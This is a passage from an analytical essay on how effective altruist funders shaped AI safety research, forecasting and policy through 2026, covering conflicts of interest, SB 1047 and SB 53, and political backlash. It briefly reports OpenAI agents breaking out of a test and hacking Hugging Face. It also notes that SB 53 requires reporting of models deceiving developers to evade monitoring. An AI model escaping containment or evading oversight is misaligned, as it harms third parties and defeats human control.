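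Cluster thinking, Karnofsky's method of weighing a decision from several independent angles, is much harder when most of the experts a funder could ask are its own grantees. The worry raised in 2016 about an echo chamber has therefore become more serious as the field has grown.

Coefficient Giving is aware of this. Berger warns against funders who think they have all the answers and treat grantees almost as subcontractors, and he says that an organisation with a good project should get money even if the funder didn't think of it. Other sources of money are also growing. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says the British government's Alignment Project has £27 million for alignment research. By the same rough estimates, Coefficient's share will fall to a little over half in 2026. But much of the new money will come from people who made their fortunes at the same two companies,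 so it may bring less variety of opinion than one would expect from the number of donors.

Mowshowitz's advice to small donors is probably the best answer available. He tells them to fund good people they know personally whom large funders would overlook, because the obvious opportunities already have money.

### Ties to AI companies

Open Philanthropy published an unusual list of disclosures with its OpenAI grant. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. But the organisation also relied on its technical advisers when it judged OpenAI to be one of the two leading companies of its kind.

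The most important tie today is financial. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, invested in Anthropic and moved a stake in the company into a non-profit in early 2025. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* cites a Forbes estimate that the stake is at most 0.8 per cent. At the debut price, it would be worth up to $12 billion.

Coefficient funds METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models. In a viral post in September 2026, the writer Kevin Bass accused Anthropic of using fear of AI to raise the value of Moskovitz's shares, and said the shares in turn support a friendly evaluator. Protos reported the accusation without verifying it. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in his foundation and do not benefit him personally, and Berger said they did not go to Coefficient. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, though they give it a lot of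 free access to their models.

Coefficient has also promised future proceeds from its own AI and biosecurity investments to malaria nets, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). These replies deal with personal enrichment but not with the conflict of interest, because a foundation that wants to do good still has more to give if Anthropic thrives.

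The conflict of interest also extends to Anthropic's competitors. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Redwood Research, a safety laboratory that is getting more than $70 million from Coefficient over two years, helped run the independent investigation. There is no sign that the money affected its findings, and few other organisations could have done the work. But in other industries, people would question an investigation of a company by a group funded by a shareholder in its main rival.

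Open Philanthropy's policy requires grant investigators to disclose family members, partners, close friends and former employers who might benefit from their grants, and to update the list at least once a year. The legal team then decides which conflicts need action. The 2017 page let readers judge the ties for themselves, which an internal list doesn't. Some ties are still made public. Berger, for example, mentions in a footnote to his letter that his wife works for MATS, one of the grantees he praises.

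### Grantees who supply the forecasts

Shorter timelines are the main argument for spending more, and many of the measurements behind them come from organisations that Coefficient funds. To explain why his view of AI progress has changed, Berger cites METR's time horizons, Epoch AI's capabilities index and the Forecasting Research Institute's comparison of experts and superforecasters. Epoch has a new three-year grant of $68 million. The Stanford Review says that Coefficient provides most of the Forecasting Research Institute's funding.

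The grants pay for the forecasts used to justify them, which looks circular. But the grantees often publish results that weaken their funder's case for spending more, such as the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk, the expert panel's long timelines and Epoch's October test of AI agents. Coefficient also relies on evidence that it doesn't pay for, including the AI companies' revenue and its own staff's experience of using AI.

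A funder's influence over the choice of questions is harder to rule out. An organisation whose funder worries about fast progress will spend more time measuring how fast progress is than, say, how slowly hospitals adopt new tools. Critics inside the movement question whether forecasting has been worth the money, but that is a different complaint from bias.

### If the AI boom ends

Late in 2025 the EA Forum essay *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* predicted a crash that would damage the movement's belief in imminent AGI as FTX had damaged its trust in its leaders. The essay's claim that businesses could do little of practical value with AI looks much weaker a year later. But share prices could still crash if investors have paid too much, even if the technology works. Berger concedes in a footnote that expecting past growth to continue, as he has started to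 do, is how bubbles form.

One commenter replied that even a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI is more than enough to justify what effective altruists spend. You can check this with the calculation that counts only people alive today. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI and a 5 per cent chance that it would then kill everyone, which makes a 0.5 per cent risk of extinction. If $1 billion prevents 1 per cent of such catastrophes:

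8 billion × 0.005 × 0.01 = 400,000 lives, or $2,500 each

Malaria nets save a life for about $4,000, so the commenter is right on these assumptions. But the commenter was thinking of a field that spent a few hundred million dollars a year. If the next billion dollars achieves only a sixth as much, the cost rises to $15,000 per life, almost four times that of nets. At today's level of spending, a 10 per cent chance is no longer enough to favour work on AI risk over nets unless you also count future generations or think the danger is greater.

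Others objected that the money might instead have reduced other risks, such as nuclear war, and that some AI safety work may do harm. One pointed out that donations to an AI laboratory and donations to people lobbying to stop AI development can hardly both have been good ideas.

A crash would also hit the funders directly. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both Moskovitz and Tallinn have a lot of their wealth in AI. Chen asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One person who replied had got an estimate of 10 per cent from Claude, but would have guessed higher.

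Another reply was that this may not matter much, because money for AI safety is worth less in a world where AI has stalled. For the safety budget as a whole, AI investments are a reasonable hedge, since the funders are richest in the futures where they think the danger is closest. The hedge does little for an organisation like Resolution, which is hiring quickly and has one funder. It doesn't work at all for global health, because children will need malaria nets just as much if AI shares collapse, and Coefficient has promised to pay for some of those nets with its AI investments.

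## How the ideas reached governments

Donors can fund safety research, but only governments can force AI companies to report accidents or switch off models. Open Philanthropy began funding policy advice in Washington in 2019, almost four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. When politicians suddenly wanted to understand AI in 2023, many of the available specialists were Open Philanthropy grantees.

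### Research centres

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank on AI and national security. On its grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy wrote that security officials often cared too much about staying ahead technologically and too little about accidents and arms races. It also worried that the centre might draw attention to AI and bring on regulation too early, a concern that looks odd today. Two more grants in 2021 took the total to about $102 million. By CSET's count, it then had more than 50 staff and had produced over 120 reports.

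CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence agencies' research organisation. He joined the Biden White House in March 2021 and brought in a colleague, Ben Buchanan, under a 1970 law that lets universities and non-profits lend staff to the government. Buchanan helped design the limits on selling advanced chips to China. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that some people see a conflict of interest, because CSET's main donor had invested in Anthropic, which supports the limits. The article acknowledges that these ties don't show that donors give orders, since donors often fund people who already agree with them. Buchanan says he answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

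Matheny went on to run RAND, a much older and larger think tank. Between April 2023 and May 2025 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $21 million in four gifts for Matheny to spend on technology policy as he saw fit. RAND helped with the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Ted Cruz, then its senior Republican, says the order contains all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to the Senate a month earlier. Cruz also cites a Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, mainly for the section on safety. A RAND spokesperson described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions.

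Cruz was hostile to RAND, and much of his letter accuses it of helping to censor social media. But RAND agrees that it helped with the order, so this is the best-documented case of a grantee shaping federal rules. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

### Fellows and new think tanks

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, places people with technical backgrounds in Congress, government departments and think tanks for a year or two and pays their salaries. Open Philanthropy provided the first $2.9 million, and Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation gave another $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

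In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that the three senators leading the work on AI legislation with Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had a fellow in their office. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license AI developers.

Horizon says it doesn't choose fellows for their views on AI risk. But Open Philanthropy said in a 2022 document that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, while also valuing "ideological diversity". The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows placed with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, and some fellows have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which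 recommends Horizon to donors, says that every fellow who finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. If so, the programme's main effect may be on who works in government years later.

Finding a law that a fellow changed is much harder. One senator's office told Politico that its fellow worked under senior aides, and another that its fellow had little to do with AI. Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan. Senator Jim Banks hosted a fellow and later introduced a bill giving American customers priority for the best chips, but his office didn't answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped. Congressional staff rarely get public credit for anything they write, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that the fellows had no influence.

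Several new think tanks also appeared in 2023. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, describes three:

- The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy got its money from Rethink Priorities, which had received $2.7 million for AI governance from Open Philanthropy.
- The AI Policy Institute started with anonymous donors from technology and finance. It published opinion polls that newspapers quoted, and had met two dozen lawmakers within a few months.
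- Americans for Responsible Innovation began with its founder's own money.

The last two didn't depend on Open Philanthropy, but both founders had been active in effective altruist student groups.

### Britain's safety institute

In June 2023 the British government put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge of a £100 million taskforce on AI. Two months earlier he had called in the *Financial Times* for a slower race to "God-like AI". His advisers included Paul Christiano, who had also advised Open Philanthropy, and the taskforce worked with the research group that became METR. That November, at a summit at Bletchley Park, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The institute tests leading companies' models, often before release, under voluntary agreements.

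Politico claimed in October 2023 that researchers linked to effective altruism "largely dominate" Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI. That is too strong for the government as a whole, since Hogarth and Matt Clifford, the official who prepared the summit, both came from technology investment. The claim is more accurate for the pool of specialists the two men could hire from, because few other people had spent years working out how to test an AI system for dangerous behaviour.

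### A threshold on computation

Cotra and the forecasters who followed her measured progress in AI by training computation. Lawmakers now use the same measure to decide which models to regulate.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) grew out of Bostrom's Oxford institute and became independent in 2021. In July 2023 its researchers published *Frontier AI Regulation* with co-authors from organisations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The paper suggested that a regulator could treat general-purpose models as possibly dangerous if they were trained with more than a set amount of computation, such as 10²⁶ FLOP. Three months later, Biden's executive order required companies to tell the government about any model they trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that models above 10²⁵ FLOP pose a "systemic risk" and gives their developers extra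 duties.

No public document shows that the White House took the 10²⁶ figure from GovAI. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, then the largest known model, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so anyone who wanted a round number just above the existing models would have chosen 10²⁶. The figure doesn't come from Cotra's estimates of the brain, and lawmakers adopted the forecasters' unit of measurement without adopting their predictions.

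A developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before it starts training, when there is no model to test. The threshold also spares small companies. A leading AI chip in 2023 could do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best. If it managed half that in practice:

10²⁶ / (0.5 × 10¹⁵) = 2 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 56 million chip-hours

At $2 an hour, that costs about $110 million, which rules out nearly every university and start-up.

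The drawback of a fixed threshold is that it doesn't change as the technology improves. On Kwa's figure of a fivefold improvement in software each year, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using only 4 × 10²⁴ two years later. Lennart Heim, who worked at GovAI and then RAND, has argued that computation should therefore be only a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ suggests that the threshold is failing even as a first filter, because Anthropic is one of the world's leading developers.

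### SB 1047

In February 2024 the Californian state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm sponsored it together with Encode Justice, a youth group, and Economic Security Project Action, which campaigns on economic policy. In California a sponsor helps write a bill and campaigns for it, so the AI safety community's role in SB 1047 is public, which is unusual.

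The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of $500 million or more, keep the ability to shut a model down, and pay for a yearly outside audit. The shutdown rule most closely matches Yudkowsky's old worry that people might not be able to stop a system with the wrong goals.

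OpenAI, Meta, Google and several Californian Democrats in Congress opposed the bill. Critics pointed out that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems and might have profited from compulsory audits. He gave up his stake. In August Wiener adopted some of Anthropic's suggestions, dropping a planned regulator and limiting the state's power to sue before any harm had happened. Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

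The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly to the threshold, saying that the bill applied to models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them. He said smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous, so regulating only the largest might give the public a "false sense of security". He didn't dismiss the danger of a catastrophe, and asked a group of experts to suggest a better approach. One of the group's leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047.

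### SB 53

The experts reported in June 2025 and recommended making companies more open about their safety work. Wiener rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, along those lines, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | over 10²⁶ operations |
| Company size | no test | strictest duties only above $500 million annual revenue |
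| Harm in view | mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage |
| Main duty | take reasonable care to prevent the harm | publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Shutdown ability | compulsory | not required |
| Outside audits | yearly | not required |
| Largest fine | 10 per cent of the cost of training computation for a first offence | $1 million per violation |

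SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047. It mainly requires developers to say publicly how they are trying to prevent a disaster, whereas SB 1047 would have made them responsible for preventing one. A violation of SB 53 costs a developer at most $1 million. Under SB 1047, a first offence could have cost $20 million for a model whose training computation cost $200 million.

SB 53 still contains several ideas from the AI safety community. In 2023 METR's founders promoted the idea that a company should write down in advance which dangerous abilities would make it add safeguards or stop. Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September, and SB 53 makes every large developer publish something similar. Companies must also report serious incidents to the state, including a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. However, the law counts $1 billion of damage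 as a catastrophe, which is a thousandth of the figure in Carlsmith's fourth premise.

The state's technology department has to review the law's definitions every year, which could correct the threshold. California has also partly brought back the audits. In September 2026 it enacted the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products, according to The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of extinction*.

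### What politicians took up

Neither Californian bill gives a probability of catastrophe or a date for AGI. Under SB 53, a risk need only be "foreseeable and material".

Some politicians do quote probabilities, but as anecdotes. In September 2026 Cruz said on television that Elon Musk had told him there was a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI would destroy humanity, as TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) reported. Musk was giving his own impression on a podcast. Superforecasters gave much lower figures in tournaments that ran for months, but a higher number from a famous person makes a better story. Probabilities can also put lawmakers off. A senior House Democrat told Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, that people who bring extreme predictions usually damage their credibility.

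At least one very senior official, Vice President Vance, has said that he read the scenario *AI 2027*. When the columnist Ross Douthat asked him in May 2025 whether the United States could pause if AI became too dangerous, he said he didn't know, because China might carry on. The same dilemma is central to *AI 2027*, but Vance could easily have reached it without reading the scenario, and no decision of his is known to depend on it. At a June 2025 congressional hearing, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi illustrated the danger of AGI with a clip from *The Matrix*. He was also working on a bill that would require AGI to be aligned with human values, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*.

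The lists of dangers spread more widely than the other ideas. In May 2023 more than 350 researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roll Call's *Experts say AI poses 'extinction' level of risk* (2023) notes that the statement came with eight broad categories of risk, from chemical weapons to systems that deceive their overseers. Sunak quoted the statement in a speech before the Bletchley summit, though he told people not to lose sleep over the risk. At the summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. They could all sign the declaration because it didn't say how likely such harm was.

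Individual people and incidents have probably influenced politicians most. Representative Ted Lieu said in 2023 that he was "freaked out" by advanced AI. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* quoted him a year later saying that being scared wasn't enough and that he would need to know what harm a law was meant to stop. In July 2026, the month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, he introduced a bill requiring companies to be able to shut their systems down. When an Anthropic researcher resigned that September with a warning about extinction, dozens of lawmakers called for action. One policy adviser said in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* that most politicians had never heard from a researcher before.

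The hack supplied the concrete harm Lieu had asked for, though the timing doesn't prove that it changed his mind. The forecasts may have mattered indirectly. They persuaded donors and researchers to spend years preparing, so when politicians wanted to act, others had already written proposals for thresholds, audits and shutdown rules.

### Who gave them the authority?

A small and unusual group therefore had a large say in which dangers governments noticed. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked on existential risk, objected to this in their 2021 paper "Democratising Risk". They argue that the field mixes two separate subjects, how humanity might die out and what its ideal future would look like. Its standard definition of an existential catastrophe includes failing to reach a great future, and the people who decide what counts as great are mostly wealthy, Western and sympathetic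 to utilitarian ethics. Cremer and Kemp call this the "techno-utopian approach". They also fear that people who think the whole future is at stake may accept extreme measures, such as mass surveillance.

"Democratising Risk", a 2021 paper by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, argued that the field of existential risk should separate the study of extinction from the ethics of the future, recruit more widely and let the public decide on its policy proposals. Cremer and Kemp also wrote on the EA Forum that some colleagues had urged them not to publish, for fear of losing funding. If that happened often, a reader couldn't tell from the published research how many experts disagreed.

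The paper's ethical criticism applies more to the longtermist case for spending money than to the laws. SB 53 addresses deaths and damage that would affect people alive now, and many people who reject longtermism would support it. The criticism of the process is harder to answer because, although elected legislators voted on SB 53, one foundation had paid for much of the advice American politicians were getting.

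In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues found that the AI safety field's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions reinforce one another. A newcomer might read about AI risk on a forum, get advice from 80,000 Hours, win a prize from a sympathetic funder and then publish on the same forum. Ideas can circulate this way without reaching anyone who rejects their premises.

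Researchers who work on present harms do not read much safety research either. In a 2025 study, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller analysed 6,442 papers from machine-learning conferences and found that more than 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination. About 5 per cent of the papers provided more than 85 per cent of the links between the two fields.

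Two of the harshest critics are Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist. Their 2024 paper groups transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism as the "TESCREAL bundle", after their initials. They trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics through a shared wish to improve or replace the human species. In their view, people who hope for utopia and people who fear extinction are both driving the race to build AGI, while existing systems exploit workers, discriminate and concentrate power. They want developers to build systems with narrow, defined purposes, which engineers can test properly.

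The paper's best point is that a machine meant to do everything has no specification to test it against. That point doesn't depend on the paper's history of the seven movements, which is much weaker. Ozy Brennan, who writes the blog Thing of Things, replied in the magazine *Asterisk* that the movements disagree about most things and that the label hides their arguments with one another. It groups people who want to build AGI as fast as possible with Yudkowsky, who wants to stop them. Singer's drowning child argument also didn't come from any plan to improve the species.

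Gebru and Torres, like many critics, also say that talk of extinction distracts from harms that are already happening. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico in 2023 that such talk would lead to "fundamentally inappropriate" policies. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Biden White House's proposed rights for people affected by AI, feared that Congress would get only one chance to act before it lost interest. A RAND spokesperson answered that analysts can discuss both kinds of risk at once.

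The evidence mostly supports RAND's answer:

- Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about it, but no less worried about bias or misinformation.
- In the month before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he signed 17 other AI bills, on subjects such as deepfakes.
- In 2025 Congress passed a law against sexual deepfakes. It hadn't passed any law on catastrophic AI risks by September 2026.

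Britain is a partial counterexample. When the government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias. But the Labour government in office by then wanted to emphasise crime and national security, so it is hard to blame effective altruists for the choice.

Raji and the other critics in Politico's report also thought that licences would protect the biggest companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to which Open Philanthropy and its main donor had ties. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson said the rules would do the opposite, because only the richest companies would have to follow them. Each side is right about part of the market, because a threshold spares every company below it, but the fixed cost of complying takes a larger share of revenue from a company just above it than from a much bigger one. If compliance costs $5 million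 a year, that is 1 per cent of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million and 0.01 per cent for one with $50 billion.

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, proposed full disclosure of who pays for fellows in Congress. He compared Horizon with a pro-Israel lobby funding foreign policy experts for congressional offices through a separate foundation. Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, says Congress needs outside fellows only because it doesn't employ enough experts itself, and hopes such programmes will one day be unnecessary.

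## Political opposition and election spending

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused effective altruists of manufacturing Americans' distrust of AI. Within a year the whole administration was targeting their movement.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Sacks claimed on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had spent $1 billion on frightening the public. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that warn about advanced AI. She traces much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. But her total covers everything these donors gave to study or reduce existential risk, including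 technical research, so it is much larger than the amount spent on publicity.

Sacks cited polling as proof that the money had worked. In it, 83 per cent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. American donors are a poor explanation for that gap, because the share was also low in Canada (40 per cent) and the Netherlands (36 per cent), and Sacks did not accuse anyone of targeting either country. Stanford's AI Index published all four figures in 2025.

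Open Philanthropy replied that it supports nonpartisan work on risks that leaders of both parties recognise. Matthew Adelstein, a student who blogs about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than the dangers the billionaires talk about.

### The warnings of summer 2026

By the time Sacks repeated the charge in September 2026, many of the warnings were coming from AI companies themselves. In late July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that companies might soon automate AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international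 effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, explained that the signers wanted governments to be able to slow AI down later, and took no position on whether to do so now. CNN's report, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026), less exactly treated the letter as a request to slow down. The signers also didn't mention extinction or give any probabilities, so people who disagree about both could sign.

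Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders signed, and so did senior people with no obvious tie to effective altruism. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a post on X accusing his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Four days later Amodei published an essay urging American AI companies and the government to jointly limit the pace of development. According to The Stanford Review, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, endorsed it within hours.

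### The September campaign

Trump rejected the warnings at once. "The whole thing is a hoax," he told Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, on 14 September. Scribner (2026) describes in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* how his officials then attacked effective altruism by name. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Mathur (2026) reports in *P(doom)* that on 16 September an account linked to the department posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist and the words "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country". Nolan and Forlini think the aim was to discredit the wider worry about AI before it led to legislation.

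The following week a memo about the movement circulated inside the White House. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that its author was a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work at the White House, although AFP's article in the Khaleej Times later called it a White House memo. The adviser portrays effective altruism as a cult-like fringe that "built the AI-doom pipeline" and prefers "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". He or she names Amodei as a builder of the network and lists his family ties to it under the heading "The Anthropic knot". The memo also covers abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, but doesn't directly connect them to Amodei.

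Amodei has repeatedly said he isn't a member of the movement. His sister Daniela told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined the company early, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". These denials are about membership, so they don't contradict the Amodeis' ties to Open Philanthropy and Karnofsky.

### Did effective altruists coordinate the warnings?

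The Stanford Review argues that they did, and gives more detail than most. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the July statement. One of Guidelight's leaders had spoken at an effective altruist conference in 2016, and Encode has received money from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. Coxon's X account was less than a week old, and *The Wall Street Journal* published an interview with him 18 minutes before his post. Three people, including Encode's lawyer and Kokotajlo, shared the post within 15 minutes.

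The personal ties are weak evidence, because AI safety was a tiny field until recently and most people who worked in it have some link to the movement. Suppose you start by giving a secret plan a 20 per cent chance. If there was a plan, you would certainly find ties like these, and if there wasn't, you would still find them 90 per cent of the time. Finding them raises the probability of a plan only slightly:

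0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.90) ≈ 22 per cent

The timing is better evidence, but it seems to have an ordinary explanation. Coxon gave a newspaper an interview in advance and probably warned a few friends, as people often do when they want publicity. The non-profits' role wasn't hidden either. Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* named both when the statement came out. The article offers no evidence that the chief scientists of rival companies signed for any reason other than agreement. It also says that Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute, but Max Tegmark is its long-standing president.

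Other conservative outlets made similar accusations that month, including Fox News, in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026). The number of outlets shows how far the accusation had spread, but is little evidence of whether it is true.

### Do the warnings make money for the funders?

In *The Resurgent Doomers*, the conservative radio host Erick Erickson argues that Anthropic wants Washington to stop its competitors from advancing before Meta's open models catch up. On the left, Émile Torres (2026) warns in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* that the company's stock market debut would bring effective altruism billions of dollars.

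The field has a financial interest in Anthropic, because Moskovitz's foundation owns shares in the company and the company's staff may soon be the field's largest donors. It is much less clear that frightening people makes those shares more valuable. A limit on the pace of development would also bind Anthropic. The company's warnings helped to make an enemy of the president shortly before it went public, and Curi and Caputo thought this would worry investors. White House officials had already advised against a meeting with Trump because, one said, "Dario's a little too weird". Meta's chief scientist also signed the July statement, which is hard to explain if its purpose was to hold Meta back.

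Erickson also asks why someone who believes AI might end humanity would run an AI company. This is a better question, and some of Anthropic's allies ask it too.

### Are the movement's values alien to voters?

The memo is partly accurate. Effective altruists count a foreigner's life as equal to a compatriot's, many of them care about farm animals, and longtermists care about people who don't exist yet. In *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, the blogger DataRepublican cites research by Rethink Priorities that gives three chickens, or 32 shrimps, the same "moral weight" as one person. DataRepublican fairly adds that Rethink Priorities doesn't claim to measure absolute worth.

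Effective altruists count foreigners equally but don't prefer them. They donate abroad because saving a life costs less there. "Shrimp over families" also misdescribes their spending, much of which keeps young children alive in poor countries. Many voters might still object to these priorities, but hardly any had heard of the movement when polled in 2024. A large share of voters are nearly as worried about AI as effective altruists are.

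### Polls before and after the campaign

Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* reports a YouGov poll from October 2025, nearly a year before the campaign. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll taken as the campaign began. Public First, a London firm separate from the American political network of the same name, conducted that poll. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers an Ipsos poll from October 2026.

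| Date | Respondents who thought | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% | – | – |
| 13–15 September 2026 | the risk that AI destroys humanity is at least moderate | 63% | 61% | 72% |
| 13–15 September 2026 | the risk is significant, or destruction almost certain | 37% | 34% | 43% |
| October 2026 | the risk of human extinction is high | 33% | 24% | 40% |

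Nolan and Forlini cite the 63 per cent as a sign that fear grew after the campaign started, but it can't show this because the pollsters were already collecting answers when officials began posting, and the earlier poll asked a different question. The polls in the last two rows have the most similar wording. Their results are consistent with the campaign reassuring some Republicans and few Democrats, but the polls sorted people by party differently, with Politico using their 2024 votes.

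People may also agree with whatever a pollster suggests. In the 2025 poll, 61 per cent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence and 63 per cent thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control, so at least 24 per cent must have thought both likely.

The October 2026 poll supports Adelstein's reply to Sacks. Respondents were far more likely to see a high risk of AI hacking secure systems (73 per cent) or eliminating many jobs (65 per cent) than of extinction. Any donor spending meant to make the public fear extinction had persuaded at most a third of it. In Politico's poll, 48 per cent of respondents and 44 per cent of Republicans wanted a pause in AI development, while 31 per cent of respondents wanted it to continue unabated.

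### Rule by forecasters

Only one of these charges concerns the forecasts themselves, and it comes from Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir. In a post that Yáñez-Richards quotes in Spanish for the news agency EFE, he compares the concern with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. He argues that the old revolutionary vanguard claimed to know where history was inevitably going, that the new one claims to know humanity's probabilities, and that both conclude a few enlightened people must restrict everyone else for their own good.

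The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* makes a related criticism from the left, that a philosophy of maximising returns lets very rich people present their wealth and power as steps towards a better future.

Sankar is right that a small group has had unusual influence over what governments hear about AI, and the employees who signed the July statement didn't say who should decide when to slow down. But forecasters rarely claim the certainty he describes. They publish estimates that differ more than a hundredfold and argue about them in public. The probabilities also played little part in the politics, and neither the July statement nor California's law contains one. People who oppose restrictions rely on a probability too. Trump's claim that the danger is a hoax implies a probability close to zero, and he has given no more evidence for it than the people he attacks have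 given for their estimates.

### Two networks of election money

A super PAC is a committee that can spend unlimited money on American elections but can't give it to candidates or coordinate with them. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the November 2026 midterm elections. The table combines figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* and Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

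| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | light national rules that override state laws | stronger safeguards |
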